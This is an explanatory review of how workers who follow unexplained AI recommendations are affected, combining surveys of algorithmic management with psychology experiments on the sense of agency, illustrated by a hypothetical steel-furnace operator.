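# Workers who follow AI recommendations they do not understand: agency, decision authority and interface design

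## Following AI recommendations at work

Many people now follow computer recommendations at work about which customer to call, which message to answer first or how to set a machine. They often cannot see the reasons for a recommendation, yet they carry it out and are responsible for the result. Psychologists, management scholars, lawyers and engineers have studied how this affects workers, under headings such as human agency, algorithmic management and explainable AI.

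In a hypothetical steel mill, an operator runs a furnace that heats steel slabs before they go to the rolling stands. The furnace has several zones, each with its own temperature. The control screen displays the recommendation "lower zone 3 by 12 °C" with no explanation.

The operator can see the temperature and fuel flow of every zone on the screen, and knows from years on the job what a slab looks like when it is ready. But the operator cannot tell why the figure is 12 degrees or why the change should happen now. The reason might be a drifting sensor, thinner slabs further up the line, or just a rise in the price of gas. The operator also does not know whether the change is meant to improve the steel or lower the fuel bill, or how large the margin of error is.

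The operator can type in the recommended setting, try a smaller change, or leave zone 3 alone. Company rules allow a refusal, but it requires a written reason, while accepting takes one keystroke, and the next slab is due in two minutes. An operator who refuses may have only a hunch to justify overriding the system's figure. If the steel comes out too cold to roll, the operator's name is on the shift log whether or not they followed the recommendation.

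### Recommendations, orders, alarms and automation

*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. An AI recommendation, then, is an output that proposes an action or decision, which a person carries out, changes or rejects.

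An AI recommendation supplies a response, as full automation does, but leaves the decision and the blame with the operator. If the shift supervisor orders the operator to lower the setting for zone 3, the operator has to comply, and the supervisor shares the blame if it goes wrong. An alarm reports a condition, such as zone 3 being above its limit, and leaves the response open. Under full automation, the control software changes the setting and the operator only watches.

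Whether a system advises workers or acts automatically depends on management as much as on software. In *Algorithmic management in a work context*, Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues (2021) argue that organisations choose whether to act on their algorithms' suggestions, and that carrying out those suggestions automatically is a separate choice. A mill could use a model to advise its furnace operator, for example, while another mill lets the same model run the furnace.

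An employer can also turn a recommendation into an order without changing how the software presents it. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on how employers use algorithms to control workers, describes a telecommunications company that expected its salespeople to follow a system's recommendations about which customers to pursue. The salespeople earned commission, so a bad lead cost them money, and the recommendations often differed from their own judgment of who would buy. They pretended to comply, and the conflict ended with the company firing many of them.

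### Why workers cannot see the reasons

In this setting, opacity means that the worker cannot see why the system gave a particular output. Kellogg and colleagues draw on researcher Jenna Burrell's account of three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies.

One source of opacity is the complexity of the model. The telecommunications system used machine learning, so it derived patterns from past data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and it did not show the salespeople what a recommendation was based on. Burrell argues that such a model takes shape without regard for human comprehension, so even computer scientists may fail to interpret it. Giving the salespeople the full code would therefore have done little to help them understand its recommendations.

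Secrecy is a separate reason that workers may not understand a recommendation. An online marketplace for skilled freelancers replaced a star rating that anyone could read with a score whose basis it kept secret. Freelancers no longer knew what the score measured, or why the platform guaranteed their pay on some occasions and not on others. Platforms often hide such rules to stop people from gaming them. The marketplace's score was an evaluation, not a recommendation, but an employer can hide the rule behind a recommendation in the same way, even though someone in the company could explain it.

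Workers may also lack the training to understand an explanation. Suppose the supplier of the furnace software adds a bar chart that shows how much each sensor reading contributed to the 12 degrees. An engineer could read it at a glance, but an operator who was never taught to read such charts would be no better off, even though the company has now disclosed everything. Kellogg and colleagues think this kind of opacity is widespread. They write that most workers do not fully grasp what data employers collect about them, how employers use the data, or how to contest it.

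Disclosure can address secrecy and teaching a lack of training, but neither helps much when nobody can understand the model. All three problems could be present at once in the mill, and they look the same to the operator.

### How common such systems are

Official statistics measure algorithmic management rather than AI recommendations specifically. Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, direct, monitor or evaluate work. It is best known from ride-hailing and delivery platforms, but Jarrahi and colleagues describe its spread into standard employment, where it joins an existing hierarchy. They observe that it spreads fastest where it adds to managers' power, as automated shift scheduling in retail does.

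The most quoted figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about their firms in six countries. According to a later OECD summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. For tools that instruct workers, the type most relevant here, the shares were 90% in the United States, 69% in the four European countries and 25% in Japan. American firms also use more of these tools. According to the OECD's *AI and work* page, 76% of US managers work at firms that provide ten or more of the fifteen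 tools on the survey's list, while European firms mostly provide three to five.

Workers give a much lower count. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. A polling firm conducted the interviews in late 2024 and early 2025, and asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, did things a supervisor would normally do.

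| What the system does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Gives instructions that the worker must follow to complete the work | 10% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |

The two surveys measure different things. The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it had a single tool, even if that tool affected few of its staff. Its definition also includes tools that only collect data about workers, so a company that logs working hours electronically qualifies. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that such a broad definition mixes harmless record-keeping with intrusive surveillance, and they treat monitoring separately from management. Their figures are the better guide to how many people work under a machine's direction.

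The 10% figure, which ranges from 3% in Austria to 18% in Poland, is the closest to the furnace operator's situation, but the match is loose. The question concerned instructions that people *must* follow, so an operator who is free to refuse might well have answered no. It also covered any automated instruction, including a plain picking list that involves no AI. Neither survey establishes how many workers receive AI recommendations they may decline, and the number could be a good deal larger than one in ten.

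The Joint Research Centre uses "algorithmic direction" to mean automatically assigning shifts and tasks, giving instructions and setting the pace of work. It finds that this is most common among industrial operators, a group that includes furnace operators. By sector, it is most common in transport, and also common in health and manufacturing.

There is also some evidence on opacity, but it comes from managers. Among those whose firms use the tools, 27% told the OECD that an inability to follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations was a problem in their workplace, and 28% named unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. Workers subject to the tools probably understand them no better than their managers do.

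### What "disempowerment" means

Studies of work often describe the effect of AI systems on workers as disempowerment. Kellogg and colleagues use the word within a theory of workplace conflict, in which employers adopt technology to get more value out of labour and workers push back to defend their autonomy. On this view, employers use algorithms to control workers in six ways. They direct workers by recommending and restricting, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

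Recommending means offering suggestions that steer a worker towards the decision the system's designer prefers. Restricting means showing the worker only certain information and permitting only certain actions. One hospital used an algorithm to restrict when pharmacy assistants could restock a storage robot, so that patients waiting for prescriptions came first, which made the assistants' work more intense. The chart that opens the review pairs recommending with workers' experience of manipulation, and restricting with disempowerment. The text beside it draws on the idea of alienation that the sociologist Robert Blauner developed in the 1960s, in which workers lose control over their labour and, with it, the right to think of themselves as directors of their own actions.

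Recommending and restricting overlap more than the chart suggests. Uber's system offered drivers a ride but withheld the destination until they accepted, so they could not easily judge whether the trip would pay. Kellogg and colleagues discuss this under recommending, though it clearly restricts information too. The furnace screen also does both, because it proposes 12 degrees without showing whatever reading the figure is based on.

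Not every worker loses out under such a system. Some Uber drivers told a researcher that the app gave them autonomy, because they could make a choice at each step and string rides together as they liked. At Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, an algorithm picked out which messages to answer first. In its analysis, the word "ibuprofen" was sixteen times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Volunteers gave up some say over whom to answer first, but response times for the texters at highest risk fell from 120 seconds to 39, which seems to justify the change.

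One problem with the term "disempowerment" is that writers use it for three losses that can occur separately: feeling less in control, understanding less, and having less power to decide.

Psychologists call the feeling of control the sense of agency, meaning the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, their outcomes. Uber and Lyft assigned drivers their next ride before the current one ended. Drivers could pause this queue, but it restarted once they logged back in and accepted another ride. Although the pause button worked, drivers reported feeling powerless.

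Amazon's "chaotic storage" software put warehouse goods on whatever shelf had room, instead of keeping similar items together. The rule was simple, but knowing it did not help workers, who could no longer reason their way to an item. A picker might feel entirely in control while the software was working, but when it broke down, workers had no way to find anything.

A worker's power to decide depends on what the worker can change and with what consequences. It includes both what the rules allow (formal authority) and what the worker can do in practice (effective authority). The telecommunications salespeople kept their knowledge of their customers and, presumably, their confidence in it, but they could no longer act on it without losing their jobs.

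The same separation may exist among managers in the OECD survey. About 60% said that algorithmic tools improved the quality of their decisions, which the OECD attributes partly to greater autonomy in deciding, yet more than a quarter of those using the tools reported that they or others could not follow the logic. The distinction matters in the mill, where a button that makes the operator confirm each change might restore some feeling of control without improving the operator's understanding or power to refuse.

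All three losses affect an individual worker in a particular job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns of a different, society-wide loss, in which humans could lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces human labour and thinking.

Research on workers does not always distinguish the three. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed 216 sources on the hazards of AI to workers and sorted them into 14 categories. Threats to "human agency, autonomy, and workers' voice" appeared in 93 sources, more than any other category except job loss and stress. They define this category as workers having less control and empowerment regarding their work, which would cover both an operator who only feels sidelined and one who is no longer allowed to refuse a recommendation.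 Loss of skills is a separate category, with 35 sources. Schulte and colleagues caution that these counts reflect how much people have written about a hazard, not how large it is, and only 33 of the 93 sources on agency were primary research.

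## The sense of agency and how it is measured

Psychologists can ask furnace operators whether they feel less in control when following a recommendation, or infer the answer from how the operators perceive time. The two methods do not always give the same result, and neither was originally designed to study recommendations.

### Feeling and judgement

*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) adopts a distinction from psychology between the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency. The feeling of agency is immediate and mostly goes unnoticed. When the operator types a new setting and the figure on the screen changes, they do not need to work out who changed it. The judgement of agency is a conclusion reached on reflection. An operator who has to say at the end of a shift who caused the drop in zone 3 will think about what they did, what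 the software did and how the steel turned out.

The feeling of agency is one influence on the judgement of agency. *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency* (Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues, 2020) mentions others: beliefs about how the outcome came about, the presence of other plausible causes, and a bias towards taking credit for good results. The feeling is hard to measure directly, because a person who stops to describe it is already making a judgement. A measure that involves no question about control is therefore appealing.

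### From intention to effect

In a voluntary act, an intention leads to an action, which produces an effect. The operator decides to cool zone 3, types the setting, and the temperature falls. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, argue that the link between intention and action contributes to the sense of agency before the act, and the link between action and effect contributes after it.

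The older theory, the comparator model, concerns what happens after an act. It began as an account of how the brain controls movement, and it holds that the motor system predicts the effects of an action and compares them with the sensory feedback that follows. A close match produces a sense of control, and a mismatch weakens it. In a typical experiment, participants moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand. When the virtual hand moved at an angle to their own, they were more likely to attribute the movement to someone else.

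An experiment by Wenke and colleagues, which Chambon and colleagues describe, provides evidence that processes before an act contribute to the sense of agency. Participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow. Just before that arrow appeared, another flashed too briefly for them to notice, pointing either the same way or the opposite way. The key press then made a patch of colour appear. Participants reported more control over the colours when the hidden arrow had matched the key they pressed. The colours were equally predictable either way, so the match between prediction and outcome could not explain the difference. The hidden arrow had made it easier or harder to choose a key, and this ease of choosing seems to have affected how much control participants felt.

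Chambon and Haggard tested whether participants felt more control only because they noticed that they responded faster when the arrows agreed. They changed the timing so that hidden arrows pointing the same way as the visible ones slowed people down and led to more errors. Participants still felt more control after those arrows.

This extra control was an illusion, because the key had the same influence on the colours whichever way the hidden arrow pointed. If the result extends to advice that people can see, a recommendation could strengthen or weaken the feeling of control. An operator who was already inclined to cool zone 3 may find the decision easier with "12 °C" on the screen, and feel more in control. An operator who was about to raise the temperature must then resolve a conflict, and may feel less in control.

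The link between the act and its outcome is more vulnerable to opacity. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) applies the same chain to automated systems and argues that operators who cannot tell what a system intends also have trouble predicting what will happen next. Without a prediction, they have little to compare the outcome with.

### How intentional binding works

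The standard indirect measure of the sense of agency comes from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Participants watched a hand rotate on a clock face and pressed a button, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. On some trials they reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed, and on others where it had been when the tone sounded. For a baseline, they also timed presses and tones that occurred alone. Compared with the baseline, the press seemed to happen later and the tone earlier. This shortening of the perceived interval between a voluntary action and its effect became known as intentional binding. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's hand twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than at baseline.

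Many later studies use a simpler procedure, in which participants estimate the interval directly. Suppose the furnace operator visits a laboratory and presses a key, and a lamp lights up 500 milliseconds later. The operator does this many times under three conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Actual interval | Average estimate | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine pushes the operator's finger onto the key | 500 ms | 490 ms | baseline |
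| The operator chooses which key to press | 500 ms | 430 ms | 60 ms |
| The screen tells the operator which key to press | 500 ms | 460 ms | 30 ms |

Binding is the baseline estimate minus the estimate for the voluntary press, which is 490 − 430 = 60 milliseconds when the operator chooses the key. The operator also underestimated the true interval by 70 milliseconds, but this raw error is not binding, because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) criticises several studies for treating the two as the same. In this example, binding halves when the screen picks the key. If the same drop appeared in enough people, a researcher who accepts the measure would conclude that following the screen weakened the sense of agency.

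The method yields a number, whereas a yes-or-no question yields only "me" or "not me". But Limerick and colleagues warn that it may not suit actions over longer timescales, since researchers typically measure binding over less than a second. A furnace zone takes far longer than that to cool, so at the mill the test could cover the delay between the operator's keystroke and the screen's confirmation, but hardly the delay between the keystroke and the change in the steel.

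### The autopilot experiment

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used both methods to study automation in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). They recruited 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying aircraft, and sat them at a flight simulator.

The simulated aircraft followed a set path until another aircraft appeared on it, which the display marked with a red circle. Avoiding it took a new heading, which someone or something had to choose, enter with a scroll wheel and engage with a button. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants then estimated the delay between engagement and message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The system detected the conflict every time, but the division of the remaining work varied:

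| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | System | System | Person |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

Under full automation, participants only watched the manoeuvre, and they timed the delay from a light and a sound that marked engagement. Each person completed nine trials at each level of automation, three for each delay, with the levels in random order. After each set of nine, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement).

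The sense of agency fell on both measures each time the system did more. People judged the delay to be longer and rated their own part lower, and the differences were statistically significant at every step. Automation had no significant effect on the time estimates at the shortest delay, so the pattern in those estimates comes from the two longer delays.

Berberian and colleagues also found that the two measures correlated within each person, with an average correlation of −0.84, and took this as support for binding as a measure of agency. This support is weaker than it looks, because each correlation is calculated from only four points and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly, whether or not they reflect the same experience.

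The condition in the second row of the table comes closest to following a recommendation. The system displayed a heading, and the participant dialled it in and engaged it, much as the furnace operator types in the lower setting. Participants did the same manual work as under full operator control. The only difference was that the system chose the heading, yet participants felt they had caused less. Berberian and colleagues infer that people feel in control partly because they generate possible actions and choose between them.

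The experiment provides much weaker evidence about opacity. Participants could see the other aircraft, and the suggested heading was one that would avoid it, so the reason for the advice was fairly plain. Berberian and colleagues varied who chose the heading but not whether it came with an explanation. Their result therefore cannot show whether unexplained advice reduces people's sense of agency more than explained advice does, or whether an explanation would restore any of it. They also describe no option to reject the system's heading, which makes the condition closer to an instruction than to advice. The result does not hold for every kind of help, since Pagliari and colleagues discuss it alongside later studies in which assistance that improved people's performance increased their sense of agency.

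### Does binding measure agency?

Half of the evidence from the autopilot experiment depends on treating time estimates as a sign of agency, which psychologists dispute. Hoerl and colleagues point to a flaw in the original experiment of 2002. Participants could plausibly believe that a button press caused the tone, but not that an involuntary twitch did, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the movement was voluntary. People expect causes and effects to be close together in time, and that expectation alone might shorten the interval they perceive. Hoerl and colleagues cite an experiment in which binding appeared even when a machine pressed the button, although it was weaker than when a person did.

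*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) is the strongest challenge to using binding as a measure of agency. In virtual reality, participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button move by itself. Binding was as large when people watched the hand as when they pressed the button themselves, as long as what they saw and felt was the same.

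Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to repeat this result in three experiments with 26 people each, and failed every time. These are the average interval estimates:

| Experiment | Pressed the button | Watched a hand press it | Button moved by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| 2 | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| 3 | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

In all three, the interval seemed shortest to people who had pressed the button themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspect that Suzuki and colleagues missed this difference because the earlier study's hand tracking was less precise. They had first suspected that estimates in that study drifted towards the average interval, but their own data did not support this explanation. They conclude that intention, not perceived causation, produces binding.

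That conclusion goes further than their design allows. People who press a button both intend to act and move a finger, while people who watch a virtual hand do neither. To separate intention from movement, an experiment needs a condition in which the finger moves without the person intending it. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) included one in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*. Their participants' estimates of the interval were no shorter for voluntary movements than for passive ones, but both were shorter than for an event outside the body. Kong, Vernet and Farnè describe a similar experiment in virtual reality, in which the experimenter pressed the participant's finger onto the button to light a bulb. The data favoured no difference between voluntary and passive presses by about nine to one for a nearby bulb and four to one for a distant one. *My avatar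 moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) reports more compression for passive actions than for active ones at delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds, the reverse of intentional binding.

Earlier studies tended to find stronger binding for voluntary action, so the question is still open. But a change in binding alone is no longer good evidence of a change in the sense of agency.

This criticism affects the autopilot result less than most. Participants pressed the same button at the first three levels of automation, so the sensation of movement cannot explain why their estimates lengthened from one level to the next, but a belief about causation might. Hoerl and colleagues argue that the more actively people take part in bringing about an event, the more reason they have to think they caused it, and that this alone could strengthen binding. On their account, participants who only dialled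 in the system's heading had become less convinced that their own action resolved the conflict. The ratings, which do not depend on binding, show the same pattern, though each person gave only one rating at each level.

### Measuring the decision itself

Measures of binding cover only the time between the key press and its effect. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026), who also led the 2024 experiments on binding, proposes to measure what comes earlier. Kong distinguishes decision-level agency, the experience of having formed and committed to a decision oneself, from agency over outcomes ("I made the light turn on") and over bodily movements ("I moved my hand"). A person can experience decision-level agency without moving, for instance by deciding to leave zone 3 alone. Kong finds decision-level agency almost absent from current research.

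*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) gives an example of how the levels can separate. An experimenter tells a participant to pick up object A, and the participant does so. The participant may feel fully in control of the hand and the result, but the experimenter made the decision. The furnace operator who accepts the recommendation is in much the same position, having typed the figure that changed the setting. A test that starts with the keystroke might not detect a problem, because the recommendation had already influenced the decision.

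In a recent experiment, a test of this kind failed to detect a difference between people making a choice and a computer making it for them. In the second of two online studies in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), 50 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In one condition they picked the direction with an arrow key. In the other they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked at random. In both conditions, a synthetic voice announced the direction and the ghost moved. People's estimates of the intervals did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but their ratings of whether they had caused the movement did. They mostly said they had caused it when they had picked the direction, and mostly denied it when they had pressed the spacebar, even if they won points.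 The players were instructing a computer rather than taking instructions from one, so the result applies only partly to the mill.

Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI system will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency but leave outcome-based measures unchanged. The proposed test would compare choices people made unaided with choices they adopted after an "AI agent" strongly suggested them. Kong offers no data yet, and the autopilot experiment gives some reason to doubt that outcome-based measures would stay unchanged. When the system took over the choice of heading, two such measures changed: time estimates lengthened, and people felt they had caused less of the manoeuvre. People may have noticed the loss of this choice more than the loss of a left-or-right choice in a game because choosing a heading took more thought.

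Asking about the decision also has a weakness, because people can rate their decision-level agency highly even when they were heavily influenced. Toida illustrates this with forcing, a stage magic technique in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels that the choice was free. Toida separates three beliefs that a single rating would combine: that one made the decision, that one could have chosen something else, and that nobody guided the choice. The furnace operator might sincerely hold the first two and reject the third. After months of seeing the system's figures, the operator might come to regard a 12-degree cut as their own idea and hold all three.

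## Whether following recommendations weakens the sense of agency

People who act on a recommendation without knowing the reason for it may well feel less in control than people who decide for themselves. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because almost none of the relevant experiments varied whether people knew the reason for their actions. In these experiments, people tend to feel less in control when someone or something else picks their action, but they can also feel more in control when help improves their results.

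A recommendation also changes several things at once, each of which could separately strengthen or weaken the sense of agency. When "lower zone 3 by 12 °C" appears on the screen, the furnace operator may stop considering other settings. Having to give a written reason for refusing adds some pressure to comply. The operator may find it harder to predict what the change will do, and the steel may come out better or worse than it would have at the operator's own setting. The operator might feel less in control because the figure came from the screen, but more in control because the slabs roll well.

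### Fewer options to consider

In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, Barlas and Obhi (2013) tested whether having more options strengthens intentional binding. Their 23 participants pressed a button on a pad of seven and heard a tone 200 milliseconds later. In some blocks of trials they had to press one particular button, and in others they could choose among three buttons or all seven. Every button produced the same tone. Barlas and Obhi measured binding with the clock method of the 2002 experiment, again with presses alone and tones alone as the baseline.

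Binding rose with the number of buttons. The reported averages work out as follows, with a minus sign where the tone shifted the wrong way:

| Buttons allowed | Press shifts towards tone | Tone shifts towards press | Overall binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 ms | −11 ms | 12 ms |
| Three | 6 ms | 24 ms | 30 ms |
| Seven | 47 ms | 20 ms | 67 ms |

For overall binding, only the difference between seven buttons and one was statistically significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction. It would have narrowly missed significance on a standard two-tailed test. The shifts in when people judged the button press to have happened are also hard to interpret. When a tone followed, people judged their press to have happened at almost the same moment in all three conditions. The shift was largest with seven buttons because people judged a press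 without a tone to be earlier in that condition, which may have little to do with how they linked the press to the tone.

The experiment included no ratings of control, as the review *Social Agency as a continuum* points out, but later ones did. Barlas's slides for a talk, *Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions* (2022), summarise several experiments in which people reported more control and showed more binding when they chose which key to press than when they followed an instruction. The effect of choice seems more reliable for ratings than for binding. Toida cites a 2019 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which choice changed people's ratings but not their binding. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* notes that participants in the 2002 experiment showed strong binding even though they had only one key to press.

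A recommendation restricts the operator less than the one-button condition restricted participants, because the operator can still type any figure. A control screen that accepted only the recommended setting would be a closer match. How far a recommendation narrows the options depends on whether the operator still considers the others, which Barlas and Obhi did not study. Their buttons were also interchangeable, so participants had no reason to prefer one, whereas an operator may have good reason to prefer 8 degrees to 12.

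### Pressure to comply

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) studied people acting under orders. They tested female students in pairs, with 60 women in the first experiment and 22 in the second. One woman in each pair was the "agent" and the other the "victim", and they later swapped roles. On each trial the agent pressed one of two keys. One key earned her 5 pence and harmed the victim, either by taking 5 pence from her or by giving her a painful electric shock. The other key neither earned the agent money nor harmed the victim. Both keys produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay.

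In the free-choice condition, the agent decided which key to press while the experimenter looked away. In the coercive condition, the experimenter stood next to her and told her which key to press. Agents judged the delay to be longer under orders than under free choice, with averages of 437 and 370 milliseconds in the first experiment and 424.5 and 366 in the second. The estimates under orders were about the same as when the experimenter pressed the agent's finger down for her. They were longer than under free choice whether or not the order was to cause harm, so distress at hurting someone is unlikely to explain the result.

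Agents in the second experiment also rated how responsible they felt, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The averages were 87% when they chose freely, 35% under orders and 18% when the experimenter moved their finger. They therefore felt more responsible when obeying an order than when they had no part in the action, even though their time estimates were similar in the two conditions.

In the first experiment, the free-choice trials always came before the orders, so estimates that lengthened as people tired would have looked like an effect of coercion. But Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, again found a reduced sense of agency in people following orders. They also found it was reduced in the people giving the orders, compared with when those people acted for themselves. When someone following an order feels less responsible, the person who gave it does not necessarily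 feel more responsible. Similarly, if the furnace operator feels less responsible for a setting, the engineers who built the system may not feel any more responsible for it.

An order both removes a choice and adds pressure, and either could have caused the drop. An experiment with much milder instructions suggests that losing the choice may be enough. Barlas (2019), in *When robots tell you what to do*, had 60 people press a left or right key to produce a tone. They chose the key themselves or followed an instruction ("Left!") from a person or a small humanoid robot. Binding and ratings of control were both higher when people chose freely. In a second experiment with 48 people, the key press changed the expression on a face, and both measures were again higher with free choice.

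The effects were modest. According to Barlas's slides, the difference between choosing and being instructed accounted for 6% to 11% of the variation that other factors in the experiments did not explain. Whether the instruction came from the person or the robot made no significant difference.

Neither Barlas nor Caspar and colleagues compared a mild instruction with a stern order for the same action, so it remains unclear how much pressure adds to the effect on agency. The mill's requirement to give a written reason falls somewhere between a mild instruction and a stern order. It puts less pressure on the operator than an experimenter standing over them would, but unlike Barlas's participants, the operator has something to lose by making the wrong choice.

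### Predictable results

As the comparator model predicts, people also feel more in control when their actions have the effects they expect. In Barlas and Kopp (2018), *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, participants pressed an arrow key and then saw an arrow that randomly pointed in the same direction or a different one. They either followed an instruction or chose among two, three or four keys. The number of choices and the match between key and arrow independently affected intentional binding. A worker could therefore lose some sense of agency when the AI system selects the action, and more when the result is unexpected.

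The steps between an action and its outcome also affect the sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) first taught participants that moving one finger produced one tone and moving another finger produced a second tone. Later, each movement also set off a robot hand, which moved either the same finger or a different one. Binding was stronger when people heard the tone they expected, but only if the robot hand had moved the matching finger. Similarly, if the mill operator lowered zone 3 and the software also adjusted zone 4, the operator might feel less in control of the steel even if it came out exactly as expected.

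An opaque recommendation can still have predictable results. Participants learned which finger produced which tone even though the pairing was arbitrary. After a few hundred shifts, the furnace operator may know just as well that following the screen produces steel that rolls properly, without knowing why. If the sense of agency depends on predictability, an opaque recommendation could weaken it at first and do less damage later. The operator's confidence would then rest on the system's record, and the operator might have no warning when conditions change and that record no longer predicts the results.

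### Better results

*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) provides the strongest contrary evidence. In the experiment, 17 students were asked to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible, using one key to turn it left and another to turn it right. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, it responded to every key press. In the other half, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away. After each trial, participants rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

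| Delay | Key presses ignored with help | Time to reach the square | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Shorter with help | Higher with help |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Shorter with help | Higher with help |

At the longest delay, people felt more in control when the computer ignored half of their commands than when it carried out all of them. Only one participant noticed this. In a statistical model of the data, ignoring commands increased felt control only by improving performance. Wen and colleagues suggest that people infer control from success when they cannot easily trace each effect to a key press.

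Participants felt less in control with help and a delay of 400 milliseconds than without help at 100 milliseconds, even though they performed at least as well. The rating may also have measured something other than agency. A student who has just steered the dot smoothly into the square may call it "under control" because it went where it should, without considering how much of that was their own doing.

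A bigger difficulty in applying this result to recommendations is that the students were not told about the help, whereas the furnace operator can see the recommendation. Wen and colleagues suggest that automation would strengthen the sense of agency if it improved performance without the operator noticing. But they also describe an earlier computer game by Metcalfe and Greene in which players felt more in control as their performance improved, even when they knew that much of the improvement came from outside help. In one version, the game counted near misses as hits.

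Visible help does not always raise felt control. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coyle and colleagues varied how much a computer assisted people. A little assistance supported people's sense of agency, but a lot lowered it, even when the assistance helped them achieve their goals. The autopilot experiment had a similar result. Help may therefore raise felt control as long as people still seem to be doing most of the work.

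The quality of the outcome also affects the sense of agency, regardless of who chose the action. In Barlas's second robot experiment, people reported more control when the face turned to a positive expression than when it turned neutral or negative. Toida cites experiments from 2026 by Saad and colleagues in which failing to reach a goal substantially lowered the sense of agency. Two operators who follow the same recommendation for the same reasons could therefore feel different degrees of agency because one batch of steel rolled well and the other did not.

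### Opacity on its own

To isolate the effect of opacity, an experiment would have to give everyone the same recommendation, options, pressure and results, tell only some of them the reason for the recommendation, and then measure their sense of agency. None of the experiments above did this. Barlas came closest by telling half of her participants that the robot made its own decisions and the other half that its instructions were pre-programmed. The description had no effect. But neither group was told why the robot said "left" rather than "right", and no such reason existed.

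Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, varied whether people heard reasons for an AI's verdict. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. A control group answered without outside influence. A second group first heard the verdict of what they believed was an AI system, and a third heard the same kind of verdict with a sentence or two of justification. A fourth group answered in a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same answer. On 12 of the dilemmas, the AI or the actors gave answers that went against common moral norms. The AI's verdicts were in fact recordings in a synthetic voice, which a researcher played.

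The AI was more persuasive when it gave reasons. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, people who heard the AI's reasons averaged 1.23, compared with 1.56 for those who heard only its verdicts. Those who faced the actors averaged 1.12, which did not differ significantly from the score for the AI with reasons. The paper does not explain the index clearly, since it takes its reference answers from the control group, which heard no advice.

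Participants gave each answer aloud and then wrote one down privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% among people who heard the AI's reasons. People went along with the actors while privately disagreeing, but those who agreed with the AI apparently believed the answers they gave.

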